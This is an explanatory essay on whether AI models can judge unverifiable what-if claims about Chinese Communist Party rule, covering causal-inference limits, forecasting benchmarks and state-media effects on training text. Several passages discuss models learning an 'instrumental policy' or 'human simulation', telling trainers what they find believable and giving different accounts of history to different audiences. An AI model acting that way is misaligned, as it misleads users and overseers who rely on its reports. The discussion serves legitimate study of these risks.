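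Experiments can't supply the missing assumption either. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) extended the theorem to infinitely many variables and proved that no assumption strong enough to answer what-ifs in general can be verified statistically, even with data from every conceivable experiment. This holds even when the order of events is known. People can still have good reasons for such an assumption, but only from background knowledge.

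### How much the data rule out

An open question can still have a narrow range of answers. Suppose that in the lottery, 90% of towns had stayed calm with the law and 30% without it. Out of 100 towns, 90 would be calm with the law. At most 30 of those would have been calm anyway, so at least 60 of the 90, or 67%, are calm because of the law. Without it, 70 of the 100 towns would have had unrest, so at most 70 of the 90, or 78%, are calm because of it. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived general limits like these in "Probabilities of Causation" (2000). In the original lottery, where the result was 50% either way, the same reasoning gives a range from 0% to 100%.

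Without an experiment the range is much wider. The economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate it in "Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects" (1990). Imagine 100 countries. A dominant party rules 40 of them, of which 32 are orderly, and 42 of the other 60 are orderly too. If such a party ruled all 100, the 32 would still be orderly, and anywhere from none to all of the other 60 might be. That makes 32 to 92 orderly countries. If no such party ruled anywhere, there would be 42 to 82. The effect of party rule therefore lies between

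32 − 82 = −50 and 92 − 42 = +50 orderly countries

Without the data, the effect could have been anything from −100 to +100. For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the data alone always halve this range, and the remaining range always includes zero.

If we assume that party rule never causes disorder, the range for its effect narrows further, to between 0 and +50. But critics of the party would reject that assumption, and Manski warned of a "law of decreasing credibility", by which stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable.

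Data from a single country can't show what would have happened otherwise, so limits on the missing outcome have to come from elsewhere. In 2018, life expectancy was 77 in China and ranged across countries from about 53 in the Central African Republic to 84 in Japan. If we assume only that a China without the party would have fallen somewhere in that range, the effect of party rule was between a gain of 24 years and a loss of 7. This range is wide, but it excludes the 42-year gain that a comparison with 1949 suggests.

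### Beliefs that nobody tests

People can remain wrong about alternatives they never try because, as *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains, we learn from experience the consequences of what we do, but not of what we don't do. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine built a theory on this idea in 1993. In what they call a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything they observe but can be completely wrong about untried actions.

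Suppose citizens rate life under the party at 5, orderly life without it at 8, and chaos at 0. If they put the chance of chaos at q, removing the party is worthwhile only if

8 × (1 − q) > 5, which means q < 37.5%

Citizens who believe that q is 90% will keep the party. If q is actually 10%, removing the party would give them 7.2 on average instead of 5. But they never remove it, so they never find out, and everything they see fits what they believe.

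More patient people might experiment. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) examines which false beliefs would survive such experimentation, using a law from the Code of Hammurabi. An accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house, and if he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death. This law discourages false accusations only if people believe the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. Why did the lawmakers not simply declare that lightning strikes criminals?

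An earlier draft of the paper explains the difference. Young people would commit a few crimes, notice that lightning didn't strike them, and stop believing in the threat. To test the belief about the river, someone would have to make a false accusation. In a society with little crime, people seldom get the chance to accuse anyone, so they would have little use for what they learned. That belief survives because it concerns something two steps away from normal behaviour.

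"If you protest, the police will arrest you" is one step away, and some people test it every year. "If the party fell, the provinces would break away" is two steps away, because someone has to bring down the party before anyone can see what the provinces do. The obstacle is also greater than in the theory, where many people face the same choice repeatedly and each can experiment alone, because no citizen can remove a ruling party alone.

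False hopes are easier to correct than false fears. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) considers policymakers whose false beliefs lead them to adopt a mistaken new policy, and who can then learn from its results. A government with an exaggerated fear of change does not run the trial that would correct it. Unfounded warnings of chaos can therefore last for generations. Accurate ones can too, so a warning's long survival is not evidence for or against it.

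### When opinions merge

There is a famous theorem about predictors who start with different opinions and learn from the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved it in "Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information" (1962). Suppose neither predictor gives a zero probability to anything that the other considers possible. Then each can be certain that their forecasts will converge. If P and Q are their probabilities and A is any event that they might still observe, then as the number of observations n grows,

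the largest gap |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)| shrinks to 0

For example, one forecaster thinks every re-election rate for governing parties is equally likely, so their initial estimate is 50%. Another expects 80%, with as much confidence as if they had seen ten elections. Both then watch 1,000 elections, and the governing party wins 600. Their estimates are now 60.0% and 60.2%. If each had been certain of their original figure, their estimates would never have converged.

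The theorem covers only events that the predictors might observe. The safe country and guardian models agree about all of these from the start, so no amount of evidence brings them closer on what would happen without the party. The theorem also assumes that both predictors receive the same observations, but developers in different countries train their models on different text.

### Can other countries break the tie?

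The imaginary country had no history without the party, but other countries do. If the same causes operate everywhere, their experience bears directly on the question. Suppose the safe country model puts the chance of a large war after a ruling party falls at 10%, and the guardian model puts it at 90%. Of the eleven communist regimes that fell around the end of the Cold War, four had such wars on their territory. If the cases were independent, that record would favour the safe country model by

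(0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9<sup>7</sup>) / (0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1<sup>7</sup>) = 729 to 1

Several of these regimes fell in a single wave, so the real odds are lower, but the tie is broken.

A defender of the party can answer that China is different. A model with a 90% risk in China and 36% everywhere else fits the record of four in eleven exactly as well as a model with 36% everywhere. A predictor that gives the China exception a weight of 5% will put China's risk at 39%, and one that gives it 50% will put the risk at 63%. We can't tell from what has happened in the eleven countries which weight is right.

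Predictors can look at how often countries turn out to be exceptions on other questions, and at whether there is a good reason to expect an exception here. The most obvious possible reason is China's size. The largest of the eleven countries, the Soviet Union, had about 290 million people, so applying its experience to China means extrapolating far beyond the data. India's survival as one country is evidence that size alone is not a sufficient reason, but India has never gone through the fall of a party that controlled its army, courts and press.

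*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) addresses how to use data from one setting to make decisions in another. When the settings partly differ, its method gives a range for the effect instead of a single number. This seems the right model for a warning about what would happen if the party fell tomorrow. Data from other countries are less useful for claims about the whole period since 1949, partly because the Communist victory in China changed those countries too.

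### Is the simpler model more likely to be right?

When two models fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. One way to make this exact is to write each model as a computer program and halve its initial probability for every extra bit of length. A model ten bits longer than another then starts out 1,024 times less likely.

This doesn't help much in the imaginary country, because "order always holds" and "order holds if the party rules" are both very short. It is more useful against special exceptions. A single rule for all countries is shorter than the same rule plus a clause about China. A five-bit clause makes the model 32 times less likely. But a defender can turn the exception into a general rule, such as "very large countries need one-party rule", which takes few extra bits and applies to almost no other cases.

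Simplicity also seems to count against the flip world, where the law's good and bad effects cancel exactly. Many researchers assume that such coincidences don't happen. But that assumption still allows a world where the hidden coin comes up 1 in 51% of towns instead of 50%. The lottery would then show 49% calm with the law and 51% without it, so researchers with enough towns would know that the law did something, but not which towns it affected. For a calm town that had the law, the probability that it would have had unrest without it could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

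If all advanced AI systems prefer simple models in the same way, they might agree about an official what-if claim without any evidence that they are right. They could not discover a mistake by observation, because the simple model and its more complex rival make the same predictions about everything that happens.

### Learning about causes from text

Language models learn only from text, but that text contains statements about causes as well as observations. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a "loop hole", because it means the hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out models learning about causes. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, and these figures alone can't show why. But a model trained on the internet can also read that wealth pays for both research and chocolate.

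The same goes for experiments. Training on thousands of drug trial reports gives a model information about what happened when researchers assigned treatments at random, even though the model has never assigned one itself. Text can therefore take a model well beyond the level of seeing, as far as its writers have got.

Text isn't enough to settle whether China would have fallen into chaos without the party, because the writers couldn't observe that outcome either. A million documents repeating that the party prevented chaos contain no more evidence than the original writers had. Text is more helpful for smaller questions, such as how land reform affects harvests or what makes civil wars more likely.

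### Agents that adapt to change

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt gave a more ambitious reply in "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (2024). They proved that an agent which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The better its decisions, the more accurate this model has to be. Their proof involves gradually increasing how often some change occurs and noting when the agent switches decisions. The switching point reveals the probabilities behind its choices.

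This is a strong reason to expect very capable agents to understand causes, but the theorem applies only to agents that already cope well with the changes in question. An agent that copes with droughts, price shocks and new laws may not cope with the disappearance of the ruling party, and its training may never have tested this. The theorem also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment that determines its payoff, which excludes most of what governments do.

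Even an agent that adapted perfectly to every possible change would have learned only what happens when it acts. Imposing the security law produces the same number of calm towns in the no-effect world as in the flip world. Two perfect agents could therefore make equally good decisions and still disagree about whether a particular town was calm because of the law.

### Seventy-five years instead of one second

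Someone who asks what would have happened also knows what did happen, which an ordinary forecaster does not. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, studied AI models that generate video of a drive. In one example, a red car came out of a side street, and the researchers asked what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The right answer includes the red car, because it would have come out anyway. A model that used only the frames from before the hypothetical acceleration failed to preserve the red car's appearance. Getting such answers right requires inferring the hidden state of the world from what actually happened, changing the action, and then predicting the result.

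A what-if about China should likewise keep the events that no government could have changed, such as the Tangshan earthquake of 1976. But Zhang and colleagues studied only about the first second after a driver's action changes, when other drivers have hardly had time to react, and they could check their answers by rerunning a simulator with the new action. Over 75 years, everybody has time to react, and later events depend more and more on choices that nobody actually made.

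A predictor can still build up the missing history from smaller steps that resemble cases elsewhere. The difficulty is that errors accumulate. If a what-if depends on ten steps in a row and the predictor has a 90% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35%

With only three steps it would be 73%. So evidence should constrain a claim about the months after a compromise with the 1989 protesters much more than a claim about what China would be like today.

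## Does skill on checkable questions carry over to what-if questions?

When a predictor pieces together a missing history step by step, nobody can check the result, but people might trust it because of the predictor's record on other questions. A model that forecasts elections, wars and harvests accurately has probably learned a lot about how countries work, which should help it judge what a country would have been like under another government. This argument from transfer matters more now that AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans, but skill at predicting what will happen may not carry over to what would have happened. Researchers have begun to test whether it does in simulated worlds, which they can rewind and run again with something changed.

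### Accessible and inaccessible information

In "Inaccessible Information" (2020), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls information accessible if people can check a model's answers about it at least once during training, or if a model trained on checkable questions also answers questions about it correctly. For example, a model that learns to predict tomorrow might simulate the world well enough to predict next year. "What will Alice say?" is accessible because people can wait and listen, but "What is Alice thinking?" may be inaccessible even if the model uses a good picture of Alice's thoughts to predict her words.

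Experimenters can check what a person would do in a situation by creating that situation, but nobody can create a China that the Communist Party never ruled. That what-if question could be answered only if skill on checkable questions carried over to it. Christiano thought this kind of transfer was unreliable, and did not know whether it would work even for long-term predictions, which people can eventually check.

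Alex Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, uses an imaginary society that has machine learning but no theory of gravity to explain the difficulty. Its scientists train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts future positions very accurately. Flint assumes that the model has in some sense discovered Newton's laws. The scientists could try to get the laws out of it by rewarding short, plausible explanations. But they don't know the laws, so they would be training the model to say things that sound right to them.

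Such a model may learn what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which is to work out which answer will please its trainers and give that one. The pleasing answer is the true one when the question is checkable, but on a question such as whether the party prevented chaos, it is whatever the trainers already find believable. A model following this policy could pass every factual test in both Beijing and Washington and still give a different account of history in each.

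One of Flint's readers doubted that the model would discover Newton's laws at all, since ancient astronomers predicted the sky without them. This is a serious problem for the argument from transfer. Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles gave useful forecasts for more than a thousand years, but it leaves out mass. If the Earth suddenly lost more than half its mass, the Moon would carry on as before according to Ptolemy's system, but would escape according to Newton's laws. Good forecasts of the actual sky would not have shown which answer was right.

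A commenter on Christiano's essay generalised the objection, arguing that if nobody can tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer, people have no reason to trust the model's answer even when it is right. Christiano replied that the information counts as accessible only when the model's answers give real evidence about the truth, and admitted that this was hard to define exactly. His reply clarifies what "accessible" means, but it doesn't help anyone recognise a model whose answers meet that standard.

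People came to trust Newton's theory about things they had never observed because it kept correctly answering checkable questions unlike those it was built on. For example, in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations from the orbit of Uranus had placed it. People could come to trust a model on what-if questions in a similar way, if it correctly answered checkable ones that were not in its training.

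Flint would rather look inside the model to check whether it honestly reports its conclusions. That would expose the instrumental policy, but an honest model can still be wrong about China, because accuracy about actual events doesn't guarantee correct answers to what-if questions.

### How good are AI forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have proved exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecast on questions from prediction platforms.

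Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It also questions whether the systems forecast independently. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

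The forecasting site Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still finished above every bot. The gap between the teams had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, he thought they were close to competing (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

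AI systems are therefore very good at questions that resolve within months. Copying market prices would matter more for what-if questions, because a system that relies on those prices can do well on next month's interest rates, but no market has ever settled whether China would have fallen apart in the 1950s. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, and that the task is to learn how this success declines on other kinds. His first example is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

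### Worlds that researchers can rerun

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, made the first large attempt to score what-if answers. When intelligence agencies review their failures, they conclude that another method would have worked, which is a counterfactual claim. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a programme to test which ways of making such claims are accurate, and notes that hardly anyone had measured this before.

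In 2019, Philip Tetlock, whose team took part, explained that forecasters read a report on a game of Civilization V, in which computer-controlled civilizations compete over many centuries, then predicted how the game would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organisers knew the answer because they could change the game and rerun it, but they didn't let forecasters do this because real analysts can't rerun history. Tetlock's early impression was that some people who knew the game very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules.

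IARPA says that hundreds of people made such predictions in complex simulations and that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past. Its summary gives no accuracy figures, so it is weak evidence about how well people can learn to answer what-if questions, or whether the skill they gained worked outside the simulations.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with language models and publishes the scores. The researchers run a simulated world to a certain point, save it, and write a report on its history and current state. A model reads the report and answers questions about what comes next. The researchers then restart the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city burns in 300 of the replays, the true probability of a fire, q, is about 30%.

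This removes most of the luck from scoring. With the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event probability f can expect a penalty of

q(1 − f)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)f<sup>2</sup> = (f − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q)

The researchers subtract the second term, q(1 − q), which is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster would expect. This leaves (f − q)<sup>2</sup>. A forecaster who said 50% when the truth was 30% gets 0.04, and one who said 30% gets 0. If the world ran only once and the city burned, the forecaster who correctly said 30% would get the worse score, 0.49 against 0.25. An earlier version of the benchmark, by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), scored each forecast against a single continuation, so it could not separate skill from luck this way. Real history also runs only once, so 25 years without a nuclear war was weak evidence for or against anyone's estimate of the risk.

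The researchers gave 24 models the same questions in three simulations, then calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores and a general index of their capability. The correlation is 1 if a more capable model always scores higher and 0 if capability makes no difference.

| Test | Rank correlation with capability | Simple rule for comparison | Models that beat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
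| Epidemic with a vaccine | 0.67 | ignore the vaccine | 23 of 23 |
| Epidemic without a vaccine | 0.75 | standard epidemic equations | 7 of 24 |
| City, events of 5–95% probability | 0.80 | base rate | 17 of 24 |
| City, rare events | 0.75 | base rate | 16 of 24 |
| Strategy game, events of 5–95% probability | 0.18 | base rate | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game, rare events | 0.34 | base rate | 9 of 24 |
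| Strategy game, after learning a new fact | 0.38 | base rate | 0 of 24 |

Wherever they could, the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting, so models that think for longer might do better.

### A vaccine in a simulated epidemic

The vaccine test comes closest to a real what-if question about policy. Each simulated region has 5,000 people and a disease that has been spreading for 20 days. On day 21, a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population receives a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. Given these details and a description of how the disease behaves, the models had to forecast the number of new infections by day 40 and by day 60.

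More capable models made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.85). All 23 models in this comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, so they did more than continue the existing trend.

The advantage of the more capable models was greatest at the lowest coverage, where the correlation was 0.70. At the highest it was only 0.25. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If one case leads to R others in a population without immunity, then after a share v has been vaccinated it leads to about

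R × (1 − 0.95v)

In the four regions, R ranged from 1.8 to 3.9. At 90% coverage, each case of even the most contagious disease causes only 3.9 × 0.145 ≈ 0.6 new cases, so every outbreak dies out and even a weak model can predict that few people will fall ill. At 25% coverage, each case causes between 1.4 and 3.0 new cases, so the epidemic keeps growing and a forecaster has to work out how fast.

Only seven of 24 models, most of them among the most capable, forecast better than the standard epidemic equations when there was no vaccine. These equations assume that new infections rise with the number of infected people and the share of people who can still catch the disease. The report given to the models contained everything needed to use the equations, so most models had enough information to make a better forecast than they did.

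Chinese epidemiologists used a much more detailed model of this kind in 2022 to estimate what would happen without zero-COVID. The vaccine test therefore gives some reason to take a capable model's assessment of such an estimate seriously. But the test had only 24 questions, and the disease followed well-known rules.

### A game of rival civilizations

In the strategy game Freeciv, civilizations explore, trade and fight. Lee and colleagues saved eight games between five computer-controlled civilizations at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times to turn 210. For events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, no model beat the base rate, which is the average probability of the same kind of event in the other games. The base rate was typically off by 27 percentage points, the best model by 32 and the average model by 38 (the square roots of their average scores). Nine models beat the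 base rate on rare events, but these models gave the lowest forecasts overall, which made them less accurate on the more likely events.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the base rate came from other games that the models hadn't seen, whereas someone judging a real country can read about other countries. Many important events, such as the capture of cities, had also hardly begun by turn 60. Still, the result agrees with Tetlock's impression from FOCUS that simple statistics can beat a detailed reading of the case. For a country that might lose its ruling party, those statistics would come from other countries that lost theirs.

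The researchers also told each model one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the changes were often the wrong size, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The average score after learning the fact was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the true original probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015, so most of the error came from poor starting estimates.

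Disputes over official what-ifs are usually about the size of an effect rather than its direction. Hardly anyone denies that the sudden fall of a ruling party raises the risk of civil war, but people disagree about whether the risk would go from 2% to 10% or from 2% to 60%. In the game, the models were bad at judging the size of effects.

However, this tested what Judea Pearl calls seeing, because the researchers selected replays in which the fact happened to be true instead of changing the game to make it true. If civilizations that lose their capital are usually already losing a war, later disasters in those replays may come from the war. The same problem affects the record of fallen regimes, many of which fell during a slump. Only in the vaccine test did researchers ask the models about an intervention.

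### If models overestimate rare disasters

The third simulation is a version of the 1989 game SimCity that runs without a mayor and has occasional fires, floods and plane crashes. Lee and colleagues asked the models about 940 events with a true probability of 5% or less. The true probability averaged 1.5%, but average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% across models. Every model also overestimated rare events in Freeciv.

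Suppose a government says its policy prevented a disaster that had a 1.5% chance of happening without it. A model that estimates this chance at 5% gives the policy over three times as much credit as it deserves, and an estimate of 30% gives it 20 times as much. Later events can't correct the model, because the disaster doesn't happen whichever estimate is right. An ordinary forecaster who overestimates the chance of rare disasters, by contrast, loses points each time one doesn't occur.

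Some of this overestimation may be unavoidable. Suppose half the events on a list have a true chance of 1% and half have a chance of 19%, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart says 10% for all of them. The forecaster is right on average but overestimates the 1% events tenfold. Lee and colleagues picked their rare events by true probability, which the models couldn't see, so some of the excess is probably of this kind. But the more capable models overestimated less after reading the same reports (a rank correlation of −0.68), so better judgment removes at least part of it. How the researchers asked the questions also affected the size of the bias.

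The bias would favour only some official claims. In Freeciv, the models' forecasts for events with a true probability between 5% and 95% were too low on average, and the models distinguished poorly between likely and unlikely events. If their forecasts for real countries have the same errors, they will give too much credit to a policy said to have prevented something very rare, such as a nuclear attack in a given year. But they may give too little to one said to have prevented something quite likely, such as war after the fall of a communist regime, which happened in four cases out of eleven.

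If the pattern in the city holds elsewhere, better models should be less likely to credit governments with averting rare disasters. People could test this on real events, such as bank runs or dam failures, before relying on it for events that never took place.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

Most of the what-ifs that people care about can't be set up in a simulator. For *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open questions from websites about alternate history, invented worlds and strange physics. One is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Since nobody knows the right answers, their test, WhatIfBench, grades the explanations.

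The grader is a language model, GPT-5.4, which first turns each answer into a diagram of causes and effects. The final score is the average of two scores. The first is the share of the causal links that the answer actually states and supports. The second is a rating from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer covers the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.62%, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%.

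All six models did worse on history and society than on science and technology. The gap was 8 to 16 percentage points for causal links and 2 to 5 points for the question-specific criteria. Wang and colleagues suggest that scientific what-ifs are easier because they follow more stable mechanisms, while historical ones depend on institutions and on many people reacting to each other.

They also found that the most common fault in answers scoring below 60 was a missing or unsupported causal link. Another fault, reverting to real-world conditions, affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'. Hu Xijin does the same in his essay when he imagines China without Communist rule but still assumes American troops are in the region.

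Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't mean the answer is true. Two essays could argue with equal care, one that China would have broken up without the party and the other that it would have prospered, and both could get full marks. A low score is more informative, because an answer that contradicts its own premise is unreliable whatever it concludes.

The grader also comes from the same company as the winning model and might favour its style. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with human judges' scores, compared with 0.94 between the humans, so the grades aren't arbitrary. But the human judges didn't know what would have happened either. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) also lacks known outcomes for its what-if forecasts of data series, and scores them on whether they fit the past data and the stated condition.

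This kind of grading could even encourage the instrumental policy if developers used it for training. The model would learn to write what-ifs that graders find well argued, which official historians can also do well.

### How far is a simulator from real politics?

Tetlock said Civilization V resembles the real world in that many causes interact, some moves can't be undone, and chance plays a part. A forecaster who handles these well in a game has learned something useful about history.

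What a model learns from a game depends on the rules its designers chose. In Freeciv, an empire that loses its capital may split in a civil war, and the standard rules make this more likely under despotism than under democracy. A model that played thousands of games would learn that democracies hold together better. That would be true in Freeciv, but the model's only evidence about real countries would be the designers' opinion. Other designers could make large countries fall apart unless a single party rules them, and a model trained on that game would learn that large countries need single-party rule, as China's State Council Information Office claims.

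The rules of these simulators are also public, and Lee and colleagues think the models were probably trained on text about them. They suggest hiding some of the rules to test whether models can work out how an unfamiliar world operates. That would be a fairer test for politics, where no one knows all the rules.

Simulated rulers are also simpler than real ones. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues had expert forecasters examine how AI systems reasoned about real events. The systems' main strategic failures were in judging what leaders had reason to do and whether they would carry out their plans. Estimating what would have followed a compromise in Beijing in 1989 depends largely on such judgments.

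Questions are harder to answer over longer time spans. In Freeciv, the error in forecasting quantities more than doubled between turn 90 and turn 210. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) discusses earlier research in which what-if answers depended heavily on the chosen model and changed after small disturbances.

There is some evidence that weaknesses found in simulators also appear in forecasts of real events. When models forecast quantities in Freeciv 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded their 75th percentile 56% of the time, though it should have done so at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues also asked models about real measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the outcome exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. In both settings the models underestimated how much things can grow. A model with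 this bias might also underestimate the chance that a poor country could become 15 or 23 times richer in six decades, as China and Taiwan did. It would then underestimate how well China could have done under a different government, and give the party too much credit.

Evidence that skill itself transfers is weaker. Models that do well in the simulations also do well on two leaderboards of real forecasting, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.86, but the correlation with ForecastBench is only 0.37. Once the researchers adjust for general capability, none of these links is statistically clear. In the most relevant comparison, between the vaccine what-ifs and ForecastBench, the correlation was 0.45 across the 17 models that took both tests (interval −0.14 to 0.88). Skill at ordinary forecasting may well carry over to what-ifs, but 17 models are too few to show it.

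Developers could also train models on simulated what-ifs, which have known answers and can be generated without limit. Lee and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether improvement on these would carry over to real forecasting. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock said that training people to give accurate probabilities transfers only modestly to new subjects, and advised them to practise on questions close to those they care about.

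The checkable questions closest to official what-ifs are conditional forecasts about real countries. For each one-party state, forecasters could estimate now how likely a civil war would be within five years if the ruling party lost power, and how likely it would be if the party stayed. Each country will eventually follow one of the two courses, and only the forecast for that course can be scored. Parties also tend to fall when a country is already in trouble, so accurate forecasts for the courses countries took would not prove that the forecasts for the other courses were right. But a model that did well across dozens of countries would deserve much more trust on China than one that had only predicted next month's prices.

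*Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes tournaments for predicting past events as another source of feedback. For example, forecasters could predict what a closed archive contains and check their answers when it opens. A model could predict how many Chinese Communist Party leaders had been ready to compromise with the students in 1989, and researchers could check the prediction if the party's records from that year ever became public. A correct prediction would be good evidence that the model was accurate about the party's leadership at the time, which is the starting point for any account of a China without the crackdown.

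## What do today's language models say about such claims, and why?

In January 2025, a contributor to the Internet Governance Project's blog asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, whether Xi Jinping was an authoritarian dictator. The model answered, in Korean, that Xi had concentrated power but that his leadership was seen in China as "a necessary condition for economic growth and national stability". That view implies the counterfactual claim that growth and stability would have failed without Xi's leadership.

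An answer like this could have three sources. The training text may be full of it, the developer may have used loyalty training to reward it, or the model may have weighed what it learned about many countries and judged it true. The wording could be the same whatever the source, but the answer should change in different ways when someone varies the question:

| Source of the answer | Same question in another language | Same question about another country | Same question to another developer's model |
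|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | follows what people write in that language | follows what people write about that country | similar if the training text is similar |
| Loyalty training | can stay official in every language | official only where the developer has a reason to protect the government | can differ sharply |
| The model's judgement | stays the same | changes only if the countries differ in ways that matter | similar if evidence constrains the claim |

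The first and last sources overlap because text is also the model's evidence. But a model that judged the claim well would treat thousands of state media articles as repetition by one government.

### Whose answer does training reward?

Even a developer with no political aims may find it hard to get a model to report its own judgement. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains the difficulty with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera, so a thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal model of the room might include the theft, while the owners would see nothing wrong.

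Suppose the owners train the AI to answer questions by rewarding it on cases where they know the answer. The AI could learn to answer with what its own model of the room implies, which the report calls direct translation. Or it could learn to work out what a person watching the camera would believe and answer with that. The report calls this human simulation, and it is a more precise version of the instrumental policy Christiano had described a year earlier. Both methods earn the same reward as long as the owners are right.

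Training gives a model a point each time it gives the answer its judges would believe. If the judges are wrong about 100 of 10,000 training questions, and the model gets those 100 right and agrees with the judges on the rest, it gets 9,900 points by always giving its best estimate of the truth. It gets all 10,000 by always giving the answer the judges would believe. Training therefore slightly favours the judges' answer, even when the judges are honest and competent.

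On many subjects, later events limit the damage from judges' mistakes. Judges who wrongly expect the rouble to recover next month can correct their grading when it doesn't. No such event corrects judges who are wrong about what would have followed a compromise in Beijing in 1989. A model that predicts their verdict gives them only what they already thought, whereas one that reported M(q) could give them new information, though it could also be wrong.

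Loyalty training is worse, because the judges don't have to believe the answers they reward. An official who privately doubts that the party prevented chaos can still mark a model down for expressing the same doubt.

### State media in the training text

The study by Waight and colleagues that measured state wording in a Chinese training collection also provides the best evidence of how such text affects a model. The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that the government had scripted and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the collection for documents that shared many five-word sequences with one of these articles. They found 3.1 million, the 1.64% of Chinese documents mentioned earlier. That is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia's own website.

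Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for phrases common on the rest of the Chinese web. Their training text therefore probably included the state's wording.

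The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an older open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on news scripted by the government, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web pages had the smallest.

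Llama 2's answer about China changed from autocracy to democracy after the model was trained on 64,000 scripted articles. The web collection contains almost 500 times as many matching documents as the 6,400 that were enough to shift the model's answers, but they are mixed in with nearly 190 million others. The scripted articles also came near the end of Llama 2's training, when text tends to have more influence. The experiment shows that state text can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much such text has affected any commercial model.

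If a model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question, commercial models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. To test this, researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was which. On average, the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions that weren't about China. The result was similar when a language model rated answers to real users' questions about Xi or the party.

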